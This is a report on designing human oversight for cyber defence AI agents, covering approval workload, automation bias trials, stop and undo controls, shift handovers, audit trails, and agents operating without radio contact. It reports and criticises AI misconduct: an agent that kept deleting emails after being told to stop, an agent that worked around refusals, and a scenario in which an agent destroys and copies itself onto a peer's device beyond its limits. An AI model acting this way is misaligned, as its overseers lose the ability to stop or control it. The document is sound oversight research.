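Defender's attack disruption relies on accurate detection and easy reversal, while Cortex relies on the judgement of the person who approves the action. Cortex marks actions as sensitive regardless of the target, so it treats a request to isolate a receptionist's laptop the same as one to isolate the payroll server. Defender allows exemptions for particular targets, but an exempt server loses attack disruption's automatic protection altogether.

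The case for attack disruption is speed. Microsoft (2026) reports that a phishing campaign took about fourteen days a year ago, while comparable recent activity took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells attack disruption, but some approval routines are still much slower than the recent activity it describes. The security provider Sittadel has its analysts check Defender's email queue twice a day, at times such as 8am and 2pm, so a request that arrives just after the 2pm check waits eighteen hours.

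### Forty requests an hour

Checking the queue more often does not help when requests arrive faster than an analyst can answer them. If forty arrive every hour and each takes three minutes, one analyst can answer only twenty, so she falls twenty behind every hour. After the first hour, a new request waits an hour for its turn, twice the average time criminals take to spread to a second machine, according to the CrowdStrike figure cited earlier. After an eight-hour shift, 160 requests are waiting. To keep up, she would have to spend no more than 90 seconds on each request.

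With a second analyst, the team would have exactly enough time for the work, but no spare time to clear the backlogs that form when requests arrive in bursts. With three analysts, each would be busy two-thirds of the time.

A SOC can also reduce the work. The figures below are invented to make the remedies comparable.

| Remedy | Example | Analyst's work per hour | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group related actions** | 10 incidents at 5 minutes each | 50 minutes | One wrong machine goes unnoticed among nine right ones |
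| **Approve a plan with limits** | 4 plans at 8 minutes, 6 exceptions at 3 | 50 minutes | The plan covers a case that nobody foresaw |
| **Raise the threshold for asking** | 18 requests at 3 minutes each | 54 minutes | Nobody sees the mistakes below the threshold |
| **Send requests to whoever knows the system** | 30 go to system owners, 10 stay at 3 minutes each | 30 minutes | The owner is asleep, or protects the system from any interruption |

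Grouping approval requests should come first because it reduces repetition while the analyst still makes every decision. Requests should be grouped by incident, so that she sees the affected laptop, account and server together. Putting forty unrelated isolations in one list saves clicks, but she still has to consider each one separately.

A plan might read: "Isolate any office laptop running this file, up to ten, for two hours each, until noon. Ask about anything else." It works only if the person who writes it makes real decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions by an agent. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked. Some participants decided whether to approve each action individually. Others first wrote rules of "allow",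 "ask" or "never" for categories such as deleting things or spending money.

The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the people who wrote them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. A security plan that requires approval for every action would similarly postpone the decisions until the incident, which is the worst time to make them.

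The effect of raising the threshold for asking approval depends on what the threshold measures. If it measures how risky an action is, the agent takes more actions without approval. If it measures how likely an attack is, the agent leaves more possible attacks unaddressed. In both cases, the analyst only sees fewer requests, so a SOC should review a sample of the cases that fall below the threshold.

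Routing sends an approval request to someone who may already know the answer. The payroll manager knows whether a two-hour interruption matters today but may not recognise an intrusion, so she should confirm the action's side effects and the analyst should judge the threat. Trend Micro lets customers name the approvers for each kind of action. A SOC would also want to vary approvers by system, since the person who understands the payroll server may know nothing about the web shop.

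### What repeated approval does to judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in fields such as aviation it takes two forms. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the company's own agent with 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails that users had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and a control group did not. A third group had the agent's ordering of the emails but not its verdicts. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue, making the agent appear to call one malicious email harmless and one harmless email malicious.

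| Result | With the agent's verdicts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed the malicious email labelled harmless** | 46% | 17% |
| **Accepted the harmless email labelled malicious as malicious** | 54% | 48% |
| **Judged correctly labelled harmless emails correctly** | 86% | 65% |

The harm came from verdicts that wrongly called activity benign. When the verdict was wrongly malicious, the difference could easily be chance, and Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. But analysts who saw the verdict caught only 46% of the wrongly malicious ones, and an agent that requests containment is also calling something malicious. The earlier rule for when to act or ask assumed that the operator catches 80% of mistaken requests. At 46%, waiting for approval would save $9,200 on the server and cost $5,400, so the agent should still ask.

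Bono recommends that analysts stop reviewing emails the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with it anyway. The trial's figures suggest that a SOC should instead hide the agent's verdict on a random sample of these emails. If the agent called 1,000 emails harmless and 50 were malicious, analysts who saw its verdicts would catch about 27 of the 50, and analysts who didn't would catch about 41. Closing all 1,000 without review would catch none. The SOC should hide the verdict only on a sample because reviewing all 1,000 without verdicts would also produce over 300 false alarms.

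The trial covered a single queue, but habits form over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who review code written by AI agents. Among 241 reviewers of code from the agent Copilot, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points over time. Reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which suggests that the rise came more from habit than from earned trust. However, across all the agents, 35% of the reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points became stricter.

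Other users stop reading permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of problems involving coding agents and users' files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

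Vendors may read repeated approval as growing confidence. Darktrace says many customers start by confirming each response and switch to full autonomy within weeks. As *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, repeated approval may come from fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a count of approvals can't replace the record of correct proposals needed to give an agent wider permissions.

An attacker could also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the agent sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of its actions. In a related simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones and succeeded 40% of the time against a system that sent most actions for review. Turan assumed how the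 reviewer would tire, so these results illustrate the danger but don't measure it in people.

Markus Nispel, a technology chief at a networking company, argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that approval becomes a ritual, so people should set boundaries and evaluate outcomes instead of clicking through every action. His argument is persuasive for quarantining emails, which can be reversed, but much weaker for wiping a server. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewing only an agent's outputs misses many of its errors, and argues for supervising the agent while it works.

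The usual reply is that people still catch errors when they get fewer approval requests with better information. There is good evidence that better information helps, since unsafe approvals in Hossain and colleagues' study fell by more than half as the requests improved. There is less evidence for sending fewer requests. It comes from workload arithmetic and simulations, and Yan's participants did worse with fewer requests, although their rules also changed how they worked. All of these tests also contained far more bad requests than a SOC would receive. Half of the requests were unsafe in one study and seven of 18 in the other, and an analyst who sees one bad request a month will probably be less alert.

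Asking for approval is still worthwhile because it can stop a harmful action before it destroys data, whereas a review of outcomes comes too late. Even with only a bare description, volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

### Making "stop" reach everything

An operator may also have to stop an agent after someone has approved its action, or when the agent did not ask for approval. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. These users rely on interruption for much of the control they previously had through approving each action.

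Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to check with her before doing anything. It started deleting her emails anyway, and kept going after she ordered it to stop. A language model may misread a typed "stop" or read it late, and other software may already be carrying out the model's commands.

A stop command therefore has to go to the systems around the agent as well:

1. The software that checks the agent's orders refuses new ones.
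2. Each tool cancels orders that are waiting, including those for devices that are switched off.
3. Each tool interrupts what it is doing, or reports that it can't.
4. Any other agents that received part of the task stop too.
5. The screen lists what finished, what stopped halfway and what is still running.

Withdrawing the agent's credentials blocks new actions that need them, but it may not halt a job that another tool has already accepted. Interrupting that job may also be worse than letting it finish. For example, stopping a database restore halfway through could leave the database unusable. The analyst needs one control that stops the job at the next safe point and another that stops it immediately, and the screen should show how long it will take to reach the safe point.

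Stopping the agent does not undo the actions it has already taken. If it has isolated six machines when the analyst presses the stop button, all six stay isolated. The button's label should make this clear, because an analyst who is trying to end an outage may assume that stopping the agent restores the connections.

A refusal can also fail to stop an agent. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another method, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the boundary. If the analyst refuses a request to isolate the payroll server, the interface should let her choose whether her refusal covers only that command or any action that takes payroll offline.

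### Why an undo may be incomplete

Reversing an action restores a setting, but it doesn't undo what happened while the setting was different. If the analyst had approved full isolation, staff would have missed the seven o'clock bank transfer, and reconnecting the payroll server later would not have sent it. By the time the agent restores a deleted email, the recipient may have missed a deadline in it. Some actions can't be reversed. Sherweb warns users of its Office Protect software that they can't undo a password reset, and a person whose password has changed must sign in again everywhere with the new one.

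Undoing an action too early may help the attacker. Microsoft advises customers to finish investigating before they release a contained device, since the attacker could resume the attack. The order of steps also matters, because if the agent re-enables the finance user's account before anyone has changed the stolen password, the intruder can log in again.

Bulk controls can hide the order in which actions should be reversed. According to Microsoft's *View and manage actions in the Action center*, an analyst can undo several actions at once if they are of the same type. If Defender responded to an attack by isolating devices, disabling accounts and quarantining files, the analyst would need at least three rounds to undo everything. An agent could draft a plan for the sequence, with a check after each step, for the analyst to approve.

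Other software may undo an agent's action without anyone requesting it. Microsoft warns that some organisations run a program that regularly makes sure every current employee has an active account. This program could re-enable an account that Defender has just disabled during an attack. The agent should keep checking that its containment is still in place and tell the analyst if something else has removed it.

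Before acting, the agent should save whatever it will need to undo the action, such as the old firewall rules. Roy and Singh's design goes further and starts with a dry run that records what would happen and prepares a way to reverse it. The agent can then include a realistic recovery time in its approval request, rather than just calling the action reversible.

### Handing over the shift

An analyst taking over a shift needs to know which measures are in force now and what will change next. Suppose the finance laptop's isolation ends at seven, just as the analyst who ordered it finishes her night shift. A list of everything the agent did overnight would not warn her replacement that the isolation was about to end.

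Microsoft Defender's Action center logs past actions but does not show whether they still apply. Microsoft has added a column, in preview, that marks each containment as active or inactive, or shows that Defender could not retrieve its status. If Defender contains a user at 03:00 and releases them at 05:00, the Action center still lists the containment, but the column marks it as inactive.

A handover for the payroll incident might read:

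```
IN FORCE   FIN-014 isolated. Ends 07:00 unless renewed.
           PAY-SRV-01 cut off from the internet, except the bank.
           Ends 08:20.
           Finance user's account disabled. No end time.
WAITING    Request 0119: wipe FIN-014. Refused at 12:00 if no answer.
CHANGED    Since 06:35 the agent must ask before isolating laptops.
           Reason: it picked a wrong laptop at 06:31.
PROMISED   Call the payroll manager by 07:30.
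```

The agent can fill in the first three headings from its records. People have to fill in the last, because nobody told the agent about the phone call. The incoming analyst should confirm each item, and the agent should then send him the waiting requests. Otherwise request 0119 could expire on the screen of an analyst who has gone off shift. The two analysts should also agree on what to do about the laptop before seven, or the agent should extend the laptop's isolation by a few minutes while they talk.

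### What the record must hold

An investigator may need to establish weeks later why payroll lost its connection. Palo Alto Networks says that Cortex records which agent ran each action and which user invoked it. These records are necessary, but Nispel points out that a log of what an agent did shows almost nothing about why. In his example, an agent fixes a network fault at four in the morning and makes three other changes while doing so. The person who reads the log later that morning assumes that all is well.

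| Entry | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| **The request exactly as the analyst saw it** | She can be blamed only for ignoring what was on her screen |
| **The evidence as it stood then** | A threat list may have changed since |
| **The agent's version and permissions** | A later version may behave differently |
| **Who answered, when, and what they changed** | "Nobody answered" is different from "refused" |
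| **The order sent and each tool's reply** | The tool may have done more than the analyst approved |
| **The measured effect, any stop and any undo** | An action may have succeeded without containing the attack |

Software outside the agent should write these entries, and the agent should not be able to edit them. Hossain and colleagues built their system this way, with a recorder that captures the calls an agent makes rather than the agent's description of them.

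The same record can show whether approval has become a formality. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) suggests measuring how long each reviewer takes, how often they reject a request and how often they open the evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. If an analyst approves sixty requests in a row at four seconds each, she may have stopped reading them, or the agent may have been right every time. A colleague can usually find out which by rechecking ten of the requests without seeing her answers.

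## Keeping oversight when the link is slow, silent or untrusted

Approval requests, stop buttons and shift handovers all need a working connection between the agent and a person. A military vehicle may lose that connection for hours. If the enemy jams its radio, messages cannot reliably get through in either direction. During radio silence, the vehicle can usually still receive messages but must not send any, because transmitting could reveal its position. Armed forces call such restrictions emission control.

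Under radio silence, headquarters can still order the agent to stop, but won't find out whether it obeyed. Under jamming, even the order may not arrive. In both cases, people have to do most of the oversight before the vehicle leaves.

### Limits that work without a link

Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, reports that the US Army is looking for agents to defend its networks under a pilot called Project Griffin. The Army wants confidence thresholds that administrators can adjust, a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, an "undo" function and a complete audit trail. If the link drops, the agent can still apply the thresholds already set and keep its log on board, but nobody at headquarters can use the kill switch or the undo function. An expiry time is the nearest substitute, because a block can then lift after,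 say, twenty minutes without anyone undoing it.

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) borrows a way of setting limits used for self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only in specified conditions. The organisation lists the combinations of asset, time, data sensitivity and response that it permits. It can also widen the limits under stated conditions. For example, it might let the agent isolate an asset that it normally may not isolate if there are strong signs of ransomware and the agent's own software has recently been checked. A commander could similarly permit a drastic step only if the link has been silent for ten minutes and malware is attacking the navigation system.

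Kang and colleagues also quantify human intervention as the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time. If the link works 30% of the time and the operator responds quickly enough in 80% of those cases, the probability is 0.24. It is close to zero when headquarters is trying to reach a jammed vehicle. Their scheme assigns more responsibility to the organisation that deployed the agent as this probability falls. That seems right, since the people who set the agent's limits made the only human decisions.

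Kang and colleagues designed their scheme for SOCs and evaluated it by reasoning through two scenarios. Its fallback is less suitable for a vehicle. When information about planned maintenance is missing or out of date, the agent stops acting and only gives advice. An analyst in a SOC can read the advice, but when a vehicle's link is silent, there may be nobody to act on it.

US policy on autonomous weapons, which does not cover cyber defence, has a similar fallback. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its commander's intended limits to break off or request operator input. A weapon that stops firing usually does less harm, but a defence agent that stops may leave malware running. The agent's commander must therefore decide beforehand what it should do when it can't complete a task within its limits.

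### Reflexes, routines, joint decisions and delegation

LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier proposed a four-level scheme for such decisions in a chapter of *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a NATO workshop held in Prague in October 2017. The levels differ in how much the agent and the operator need to communicate.

| Level | What the operator knows | What the operator can change | What crosses the link |
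|---|---|---|---|
| **Reflex** | The rule, but perhaps not that the agent has applied it | Nothing | Possibly nothing, not even a report |
| **Routine with a default** | The available routines, and which one the agent will use if it hears nothing | The choice of routine, if an order can get through | A one-way order, or nothing |
| **Joint decision** | The procedure, and the points where the agent will wait | The outcome, by supplying the missing information | A short exchange at each of those points |
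| **Delegation** | What the agent can't do, and who else could do it | Who takes over | A report of the agent's capability, and the handover |

On the jammed vehicle, a reflex might block any program that tries to rewrite the engine controller. A routine might isolate the system that handles battle information or restore it from a backup. LeBlanc and his co-authors illustrate a joint decision with a missile aimed beyond the horizon, which needs target data from a satellite. Similarly, a cyber defence agent replacing the radio's encryption keys might need new ones from headquarters. An agent on a badly damaged computer might delegate the repair to a neighbouring agent.

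Routines suit radio silence because headquarters can send an order without needing a reply. Joint decisions have no default, so they may stall. A designer should use joint decisions only where waiting indefinitely would do less harm than acting wrongly. Wiping a navigation computer probably meets that test, but stopping a program that is erasing the computer does not.

LeBlanc and colleagues make all four levels depend on the emission control in force. The same action might be a joint decision in barracks and a routine in the field, so the crew's display should show which level currently applies.

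### A development programme and its disputed model

The four levels belong to a seven-step programme for developing agents and interfaces:

1. Define the problem and the goals.
2. Choose a formal notation for describing the problem.
3. Place it in a tactical context, using procedures that military cyber staff already follow.
4. Work out how to manage people's limited attention when communication is restricted, using the four levels.
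5. Choose a way to represent the information that people and agents need.
6. Develop the agent and its interface together, testing prototypes repeatedly.
7. Train both the operators and the agents as the design evolves.

The sixth step is an improvement on the later AICA roadmap, which left human interaction until last.

For the fifth step, LeBlanc and colleagues wanted compact representations containing only the necessary information, with simulations and exercises to check that nothing essential is missing. For example, a report that agent 17 successfully ran routine 4 at 06:12 could fit into 26 bits: eight for the agent, five for the routine, eleven for the minute of the day and two for the result. A common type of digital signature, used to prove who sent the report, would add 512 bits, about twenty times the size of the report.

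Bandwidth is also a problem off the battlefield. Contractor and colleagues note that network operations centres often strictly limit how much data human defenders may request. A 26-bit report is too short to include the agent's reasons, so the agent must store them until somebody can ask for them.

LeBlanc and colleagues call the model behind the four levels "the most controversial aspect" of their programme. Hourlier developed it for aircraft cockpits, basing it on four ways people save mental effort: anticipating events, making tasks routine, following ready-made schemas and delegating. The aerospace company Thales had already tested it in a demonstration cockpit. Applying it to agents is difficult because, at the lower levels, human and software processes correspond only by analogy. For example, an agent's reflexes come from code or training rather than from practice, as a pilot's do.

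The cockpit tests therefore don't show that the model helps a crew oversee a defence agent. The levels are still useful as a checklist of what each side must know and send, whether or not the psychology behind them is right.

### Twenty-eight seconds without an answer

De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019), in *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, imagine what an AICA-type agent might do when nobody replies. The agent, Blue-17, defends one device. Its peers Blue-19 and Blue-23 defend others nearby, and Red-35 is enemy malware. The timings are illustrative. The last column adds limits an operator could have set beforehand.

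| Time | What happens | Prior limit that could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1 s** | Red-35 enters the device, and Blue-17 does not notice | Which programs the device may run |
| **0.2 s** | Blue-17 detects hostile activity | How much evidence justifies a response |
| **0.22 s** | Blue-17 suspects a compromise and asks C2 for instructions | Whether it may transmit at all |
| **3 s** | With no reply from C2, it asks its peers | How long it must wait, and whom it may ask |
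| **10 s** | It gives up waiting | What it does by default |
| **12 s** | It blocks or redirects Red-35's communications | Whether it may delete software or only isolate it |
| **23 s** | A late reply from Blue-23 arrives with an invalid signature | What it may conclude from one bad signature |
| **28 s** | It quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software | Whether it may act on another device |
| **28.3 s** | It copies itself onto Blue-23's device | Who must agree, and where copies may go |

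Blue-17 waits less than three seconds for C2 before it turns to its peers. In the approval experiment described earlier, volunteers took a median of 16 seconds to judge even the shortest requests. A person could hardly have answered in time even over a perfect link, so the request could only be useful if another program handled it.

At 12 seconds, Blue-17 is not confident in its assessment, so it takes the sensibly cautious step of isolating Red-35 in a honeypot, a decoy system where it can watch what the malware does. De Lucia and colleagues also describe a semi-autonomous version that would defer to an analyst when its confidence was low or moderate. In this scenario, that version would still be waiting for the analyst at 28 seconds, unless somebody had also given it a default action.

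The attack on Blue-23 is much harder to justify. The AICA design confines destructive actions to the agent's own host computer, yet Kott and colleagues reprint this scenario in an appendix to that design. Software on Blue-23's device checks Blue-17's credentials before allowing the replacement, but Blue-17 still starts it. If the operator had enforced the rule, Blue-17 would have ignored Blue-23's advice but left its software alone, and reported the problem later.

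De Lucia and colleagues acknowledge the danger that agents could spread further than intended, as the Morris worm and Stuxnet did. They suggest that several devices should have to approve each copy, and that a copy outside its permitted network should delete itself.

### What a signature proves

A valid digital signature shows that the sender had a particular secret key and that nobody has altered the message since. A timestamp or serial number helps the receiver recognise an old message that the enemy has recorded and sent again. Orders and reports need both protections, because a forged "stand down" could switch off the defence and a forged "all clear" could send a compromised vehicle into battle.

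A valid signature doesn't show that a message is true. If malware controls Blue-23 and can use its key, false reports from Blue-23 will carry valid signatures. A message with an invalid signature may come from an outsider without the key, or from a healthy agent whose key is out of date.

Suppose one peer in 100 is compromised, half of the compromised peers send an invalid signature, and 2% of healthy peers do so by accident. Then only about 20% of the peers that send an invalid signature are compromised. An agent that destroyed them all would destroy about four healthy agents for each compromised one. The enemy could also get Blue-17 to destroy Blue-23 by sending badly signed messages in Blue-23's name.

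*DynaTrust* (2026) found a similar problem in teams of language-model agents. Isolating an agent after a single failed check gave a 94.8% defence success rate but severely reduced the team's usefulness. Judging each agent by its history avoided much of this disruption. Agents on a battlefield may exchange too few messages to build such a history, which is another reason to prefer a reversible response.

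Kott and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which a device proves to another what software it is running. But the security chip they describe measures the software only at start-up, so it can miss malware that arrives later. They also want agents to watch one another's behaviour when command and control (C2) is out of reach, and to detect fake agents that the enemy has created to influence group decisions.

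Distributing keys is difficult too. One option is to give each small device a random selection of keys from a large pool. If each device held 30 keys from a pool of 1,000, any two would have at least one in common about 60% of the time. But an enemy who captured one device would obtain 30 keys that others might use. C2 should therefore sign its orders with a key that only it holds, and give the agents a matching key that can check signatures but not create them.

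### When a reply is late or doubtful

The agent needs a different response to each kind of problem:

- *The order is genuine but late.* C2 tells Blue-17 to leave Red-35 running, but Blue-17 has already isolated it. Every order should include an expiry time and the situation it assumes. If either no longer holds, the agent should keep its present containment and, when it may transmit, tell C2 what has changed.
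- *The signature is invalid.* The agent should reject the message, record it and try another route. It can stop relying on that peer's advice, but should not attack it.
- *The order is authentic but strange.* An order to delete the radio software may come from a stolen key or a tired officer. The agent should refuse anything outside its limits and ask for confirmation from a second person before doing anything irreversible.

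A remote stop command needs authentication like any other order, because otherwise an enemy could forge one and switch off the defence. A crew on board can also have a physical switch for stopping the agent.

During long silences, an agent that learns from experience may learn to stop sending requests to C2 if they take time and rarely bring an answer. De Lucia and colleagues warn against this because it would weaken the chain of command. Designers can make the request a fixed step that training cannot remove and that the agent skips only when emission control forbids it.

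### What to report when the link returns

De Lucia and colleagues describe agents that store compressed records of attacks, countermeasures and results. When bandwidth and power are less scarce, the agents upload these records to a central repository so that other agents can learn from them.

That helps with future attacks, but the operator first needs to know what the agent has changed. The link may last only a minute, so the first report should be short. If Blue-17 had respected its limits, it might send:

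```
CONTACT      Restored 06:41. Last contact 05:58.
IN FORCE     Red-35 isolated. No expiry time.
             Advice from Blue-23 ignored until 07:30.
NOT UNDOABLE None.
WHY          C2 did not answer. Default 4 applied.
UNCERTAIN    Blue-23 sent one invalid signature. Cause unknown.
NEEDED       Inspect Blue-23. Confirm or change limits.
STORED       Full evidence and log. Will send on request.
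```

The full log can follow when there is time. Kang and colleagues propose measuring what share of the required evidence is available after an incident.

In the original scenario, Blue-17 overwrites Blue-23's software, which may destroy the best evidence of whether Blue-23 was compromised. An agent should save a copy of the existing software before any such replacement. Otherwise, its training might reward it for a successful defence when it had destroyed a healthy peer.

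C2 should also check the agent before trusting its report. Kott and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could pass false lessons to other agents, so its records should stay out of the shared repository until C2 has compared them with other sources. If the agent's software passes the checks, the operator can confirm or narrow the agent's limits.

### Are reflexes beyond override acceptable?

LeBlanc and colleagues presume that operators can't override the agent's reflexes, but argue that people work better with the agent if they fully understand those reflexes. There is a good case for both positions. Nobody can interrupt an action that takes a fifth of a second, and a remote override gives the enemy another command to forge. If a crew knows that the agent will always close the maintenance port when the engine starts, they can finish maintenance first.

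However, a crew that knows the rule may not know when the agent has applied it. If the radio goes dead, they may be unable to tell whether the enemy is jamming it, the equipment has failed or the agent has disconnected it. Even under emission control, the agent can alert people on board through a wired warning light on the dashboard, which needs no radio transmission. This does not work for an unmanned vehicle, because nobody is on board to see the light.

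Reflexes can also have unexpected effects when many agents share them. In another chapter of the workshop report, Blowers, Harney and Wehner describe network gateways that slow down when traffic from one source suddenly increases. This may be sensible for a single gateway, but in an emergency all the gateways might slow down when people need the network most. Blowers and colleagues suggest giving the gateways different logic. That would make them less likely to fail together, but also give operators more reflexes to learn.

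The crew can't fully predict what some reflexes will do. "Block any program that the detector flags as malicious" is a simple rule, but the crew can't tell from it which harmless programs the detector will wrongly flag. An enemy who captures a device may also learn its reflexes and trigger them deliberately.

Full knowledge is therefore not enough. A reflex that operators cannot override is acceptable if it has a simple trigger, affects only the agent's own device, does little harm when wrong and expires without outside help. Developers should also test it with many agents running at once. Blocking a connection for two minutes could meet these conditions, but deleting software or overwriting a peer could not. Even an acceptable reflex should be impossible to override only while the vehicle is out of contact, so that a commander can disable it before departure if it would interfere with the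 mission.

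## Testing the operators and the agent together

Developers can test an automatic response without operators if nobody can override it. Most other actions depend partly on people, so testing the agent alone misses the operators' errors and delays. An operator may approve isolating a system that should stay connected, refuse to isolate one that should be cut off, or answer too late to matter.

A university hacking competition showed how much difference people can make. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports on 41 of the 95 participants, most of them undergraduates. Competitors had 24 hours to solve 17 new challenges by finding secret strings hidden in flawed software, encrypted files and similar material. The 41 could use an assistant that ran on Claude models. The researchers also tested four autonomous agents on the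 same challenges, using the same models.

The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, for less than $100. Only one human team beat it, although the participants had the same models available. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to vague instructions and missing context. Participants often pasted in a whole challenge and typed "solve this". Most had said beforehand that they preferred to understand a command before running it, but they rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the assistant suggested. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less.

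The comparison slightly favours the agents, which had up to three attempts at each challenge and could run commands directly. Running a command without reading it is also less reckless in a competition, where a bad command wastes only time, than on a payroll server. Even so, giving a team a capable model clearly did not guarantee that the team would perform well.

### What to measure

To judge a team of operators and an agent, a SOC needs to know how well the agent does alone, how well the operators do alone, and how well they do together. Evaluations rarely measure all three. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) cites a review of 84 papers on AI agents, of which 83% reported technical measures and only 15% also reported human-centred measures.

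| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Right and wrong decisions** | Compare each final decision with the known answer | A good average can include a disastrous mistake |
| **Errors caught** | Share of the agent's wrong recommendations that operators reject | Operators who reject everything score 100% |
| **Correct advice refused** | Share of its right recommendations that operators reject | Operators who accept everything score 0% |
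| **Time to containment** | From the attacker's first action until the attacker can do no more damage | The average leaves out attacks that nobody contained |
| **Situation awareness** | Pause the exercise, hide the screens and ask what is going on | The questions may prompt operators to pay more attention |
| **Workload** | Ask operators to rate their effort, frustration and time pressure | An operator who has stopped checking also reports an easy shift |

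Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, measured situation awareness in a simulated surveillance flight by pausing the game every minute and asking players where both aircraft were and how much damage each had taken. In a SOC, testers might ask operators which machines are isolated, what the agent will do next, and whether it is waiting for an answer.

### A test with planted errors

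Suppose a SOC shows its operators 100 recommendations from an agent, 20 of which the testers have deliberately made wrong.

| | Operators accept | Operators reject |
|---|---|---|
| **80 right recommendations** | 76 | 4 |
| **20 wrong recommendations** | 12 | 8 |

The team makes the right decision on 84 of the 100 recommendations, accepting 76 good ones and rejecting 8 bad ones. This is better than the agent alone, which would have been right 80 times, but the team still missed 12 of the agent's 20 errors, or 60%. If one of those 12 errors wiped a healthy server, the damage could outweigh the benefit of four more correct decisions.

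The improvement may also be luck. It depends on twelve rejections, eight of them right, and twelve coin tosses produce at least eight heads nearly a fifth of the time. The share of errors caught is also uncertain, because with only 20 planted errors the true figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The SOC would need more than 90 planted errors to estimate it to within ten percentage points, spread over several operators so that one careless person doesn't skew the result.

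A working agent should also be wrong much less than 20% of the time. Suppose it makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and the operators still catch 40% of the mistakes and refuse 5% of the correct recommendations. They catch 8 mistakes but refuse 49 correct recommendations, so the team is right 939 times, compared with 980 for the agent alone. At these rates, review improves accuracy only if the agent is wrong more than about 11% of the time.

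Review may still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a wrongful refusal. In this example, the missed error would have to do more than about six times as much harm, which is plausible for wiping a server but not for quarantining an email. The SOC should therefore report the two rates separately and recalculate the result for the error rate it expects in service.

The best errors to plant in the test are ones the agent has made before, including reports that leave out an important fact. Operators should know that the test contains errors, but not where they are. Software must block any action that results from a planted error, so that it does no harm if an operator approves it.

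### The Cyber Coalition experiment

NATO tried an agent with real teams at its Cyber Coalition exercise in Estonia in November 2022. Six teams, working remotely from various countries, set up and defended computer systems and a small simulated power grid at an imaginary military base. According to Argonne National Laboratory, which built the agent, no team knew the scenario or the networks beforehand, and every team also attacked the others. A power cut of more than ten minutes could take critical systems offline.

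In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned a prototype of AICA, the agent design for military networks, to three of the teams in the exercise. The prototype mapped how attack patterns, network traffic and target systems were related, and advised its users on what to do next. The researchers measured how long the systems stayed up and collected the teams' own reports. They concluded that the prototype's automated responses and its interactions with operators both needed more work.

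Random assignment is a strength of the experiment, which is also one of the few to test operators and an agent together. But six teams are too few to establish much. All six kept their grids online, so that result doesn't distinguish the teams with the agent from those without it. Even if the three teams with the agent had taken the top three places, that would happen by chance one time in twenty. Each team's uptime also depended on the skill of the teams attacking it, and the teams knew whether they had the agent when they filled in the reports.

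A future exercise could learn more from six teams by having each defend twice, once with the agent and once without, against attacks of similar difficulty. Half the teams should start with the agent, since everyone improves with practice. If all six did better with the agent, luck would be a much weaker explanation, because the chance of that result would be one in 64 if the agent made no difference.

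### People and programs in the same game

Games are cheaper than exercises and can involve many more people. In *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024), 120 people defended a small network in the CybORG simulator. An on-screen table showed each machine's latest activity and how far the attacker had compromised it. On each turn, the player chose a machine and either monitored it, analysed it, removed malicious software from it or restored it from a backup. The screen then showed the points lost. Each person played seven games of 25 turns against one of two scripted attackers. One was programmed with knowledge of the network and went straight to its target, while the other wandered from machine to machine.

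Du and colleagues compared the players with a cognitive model, a program that imitates how people learn from experience. It stores each situation, its action and the result, then picks the action that had the best results in similar situations. Both the players and the model lost more points to the direct attacker and improved more against it. The players learned more efficiently, playing seven games while the model played 2,000.

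Each side played alone, so the experiment tested neither a team nor an interface. A model that makes human-like mistakes could still help designers try out many procedures before taking up analysts' time. So far, however, the model has been shown to resemble people only in its average losses, and designers would need to know that it also predicts individual decisions.

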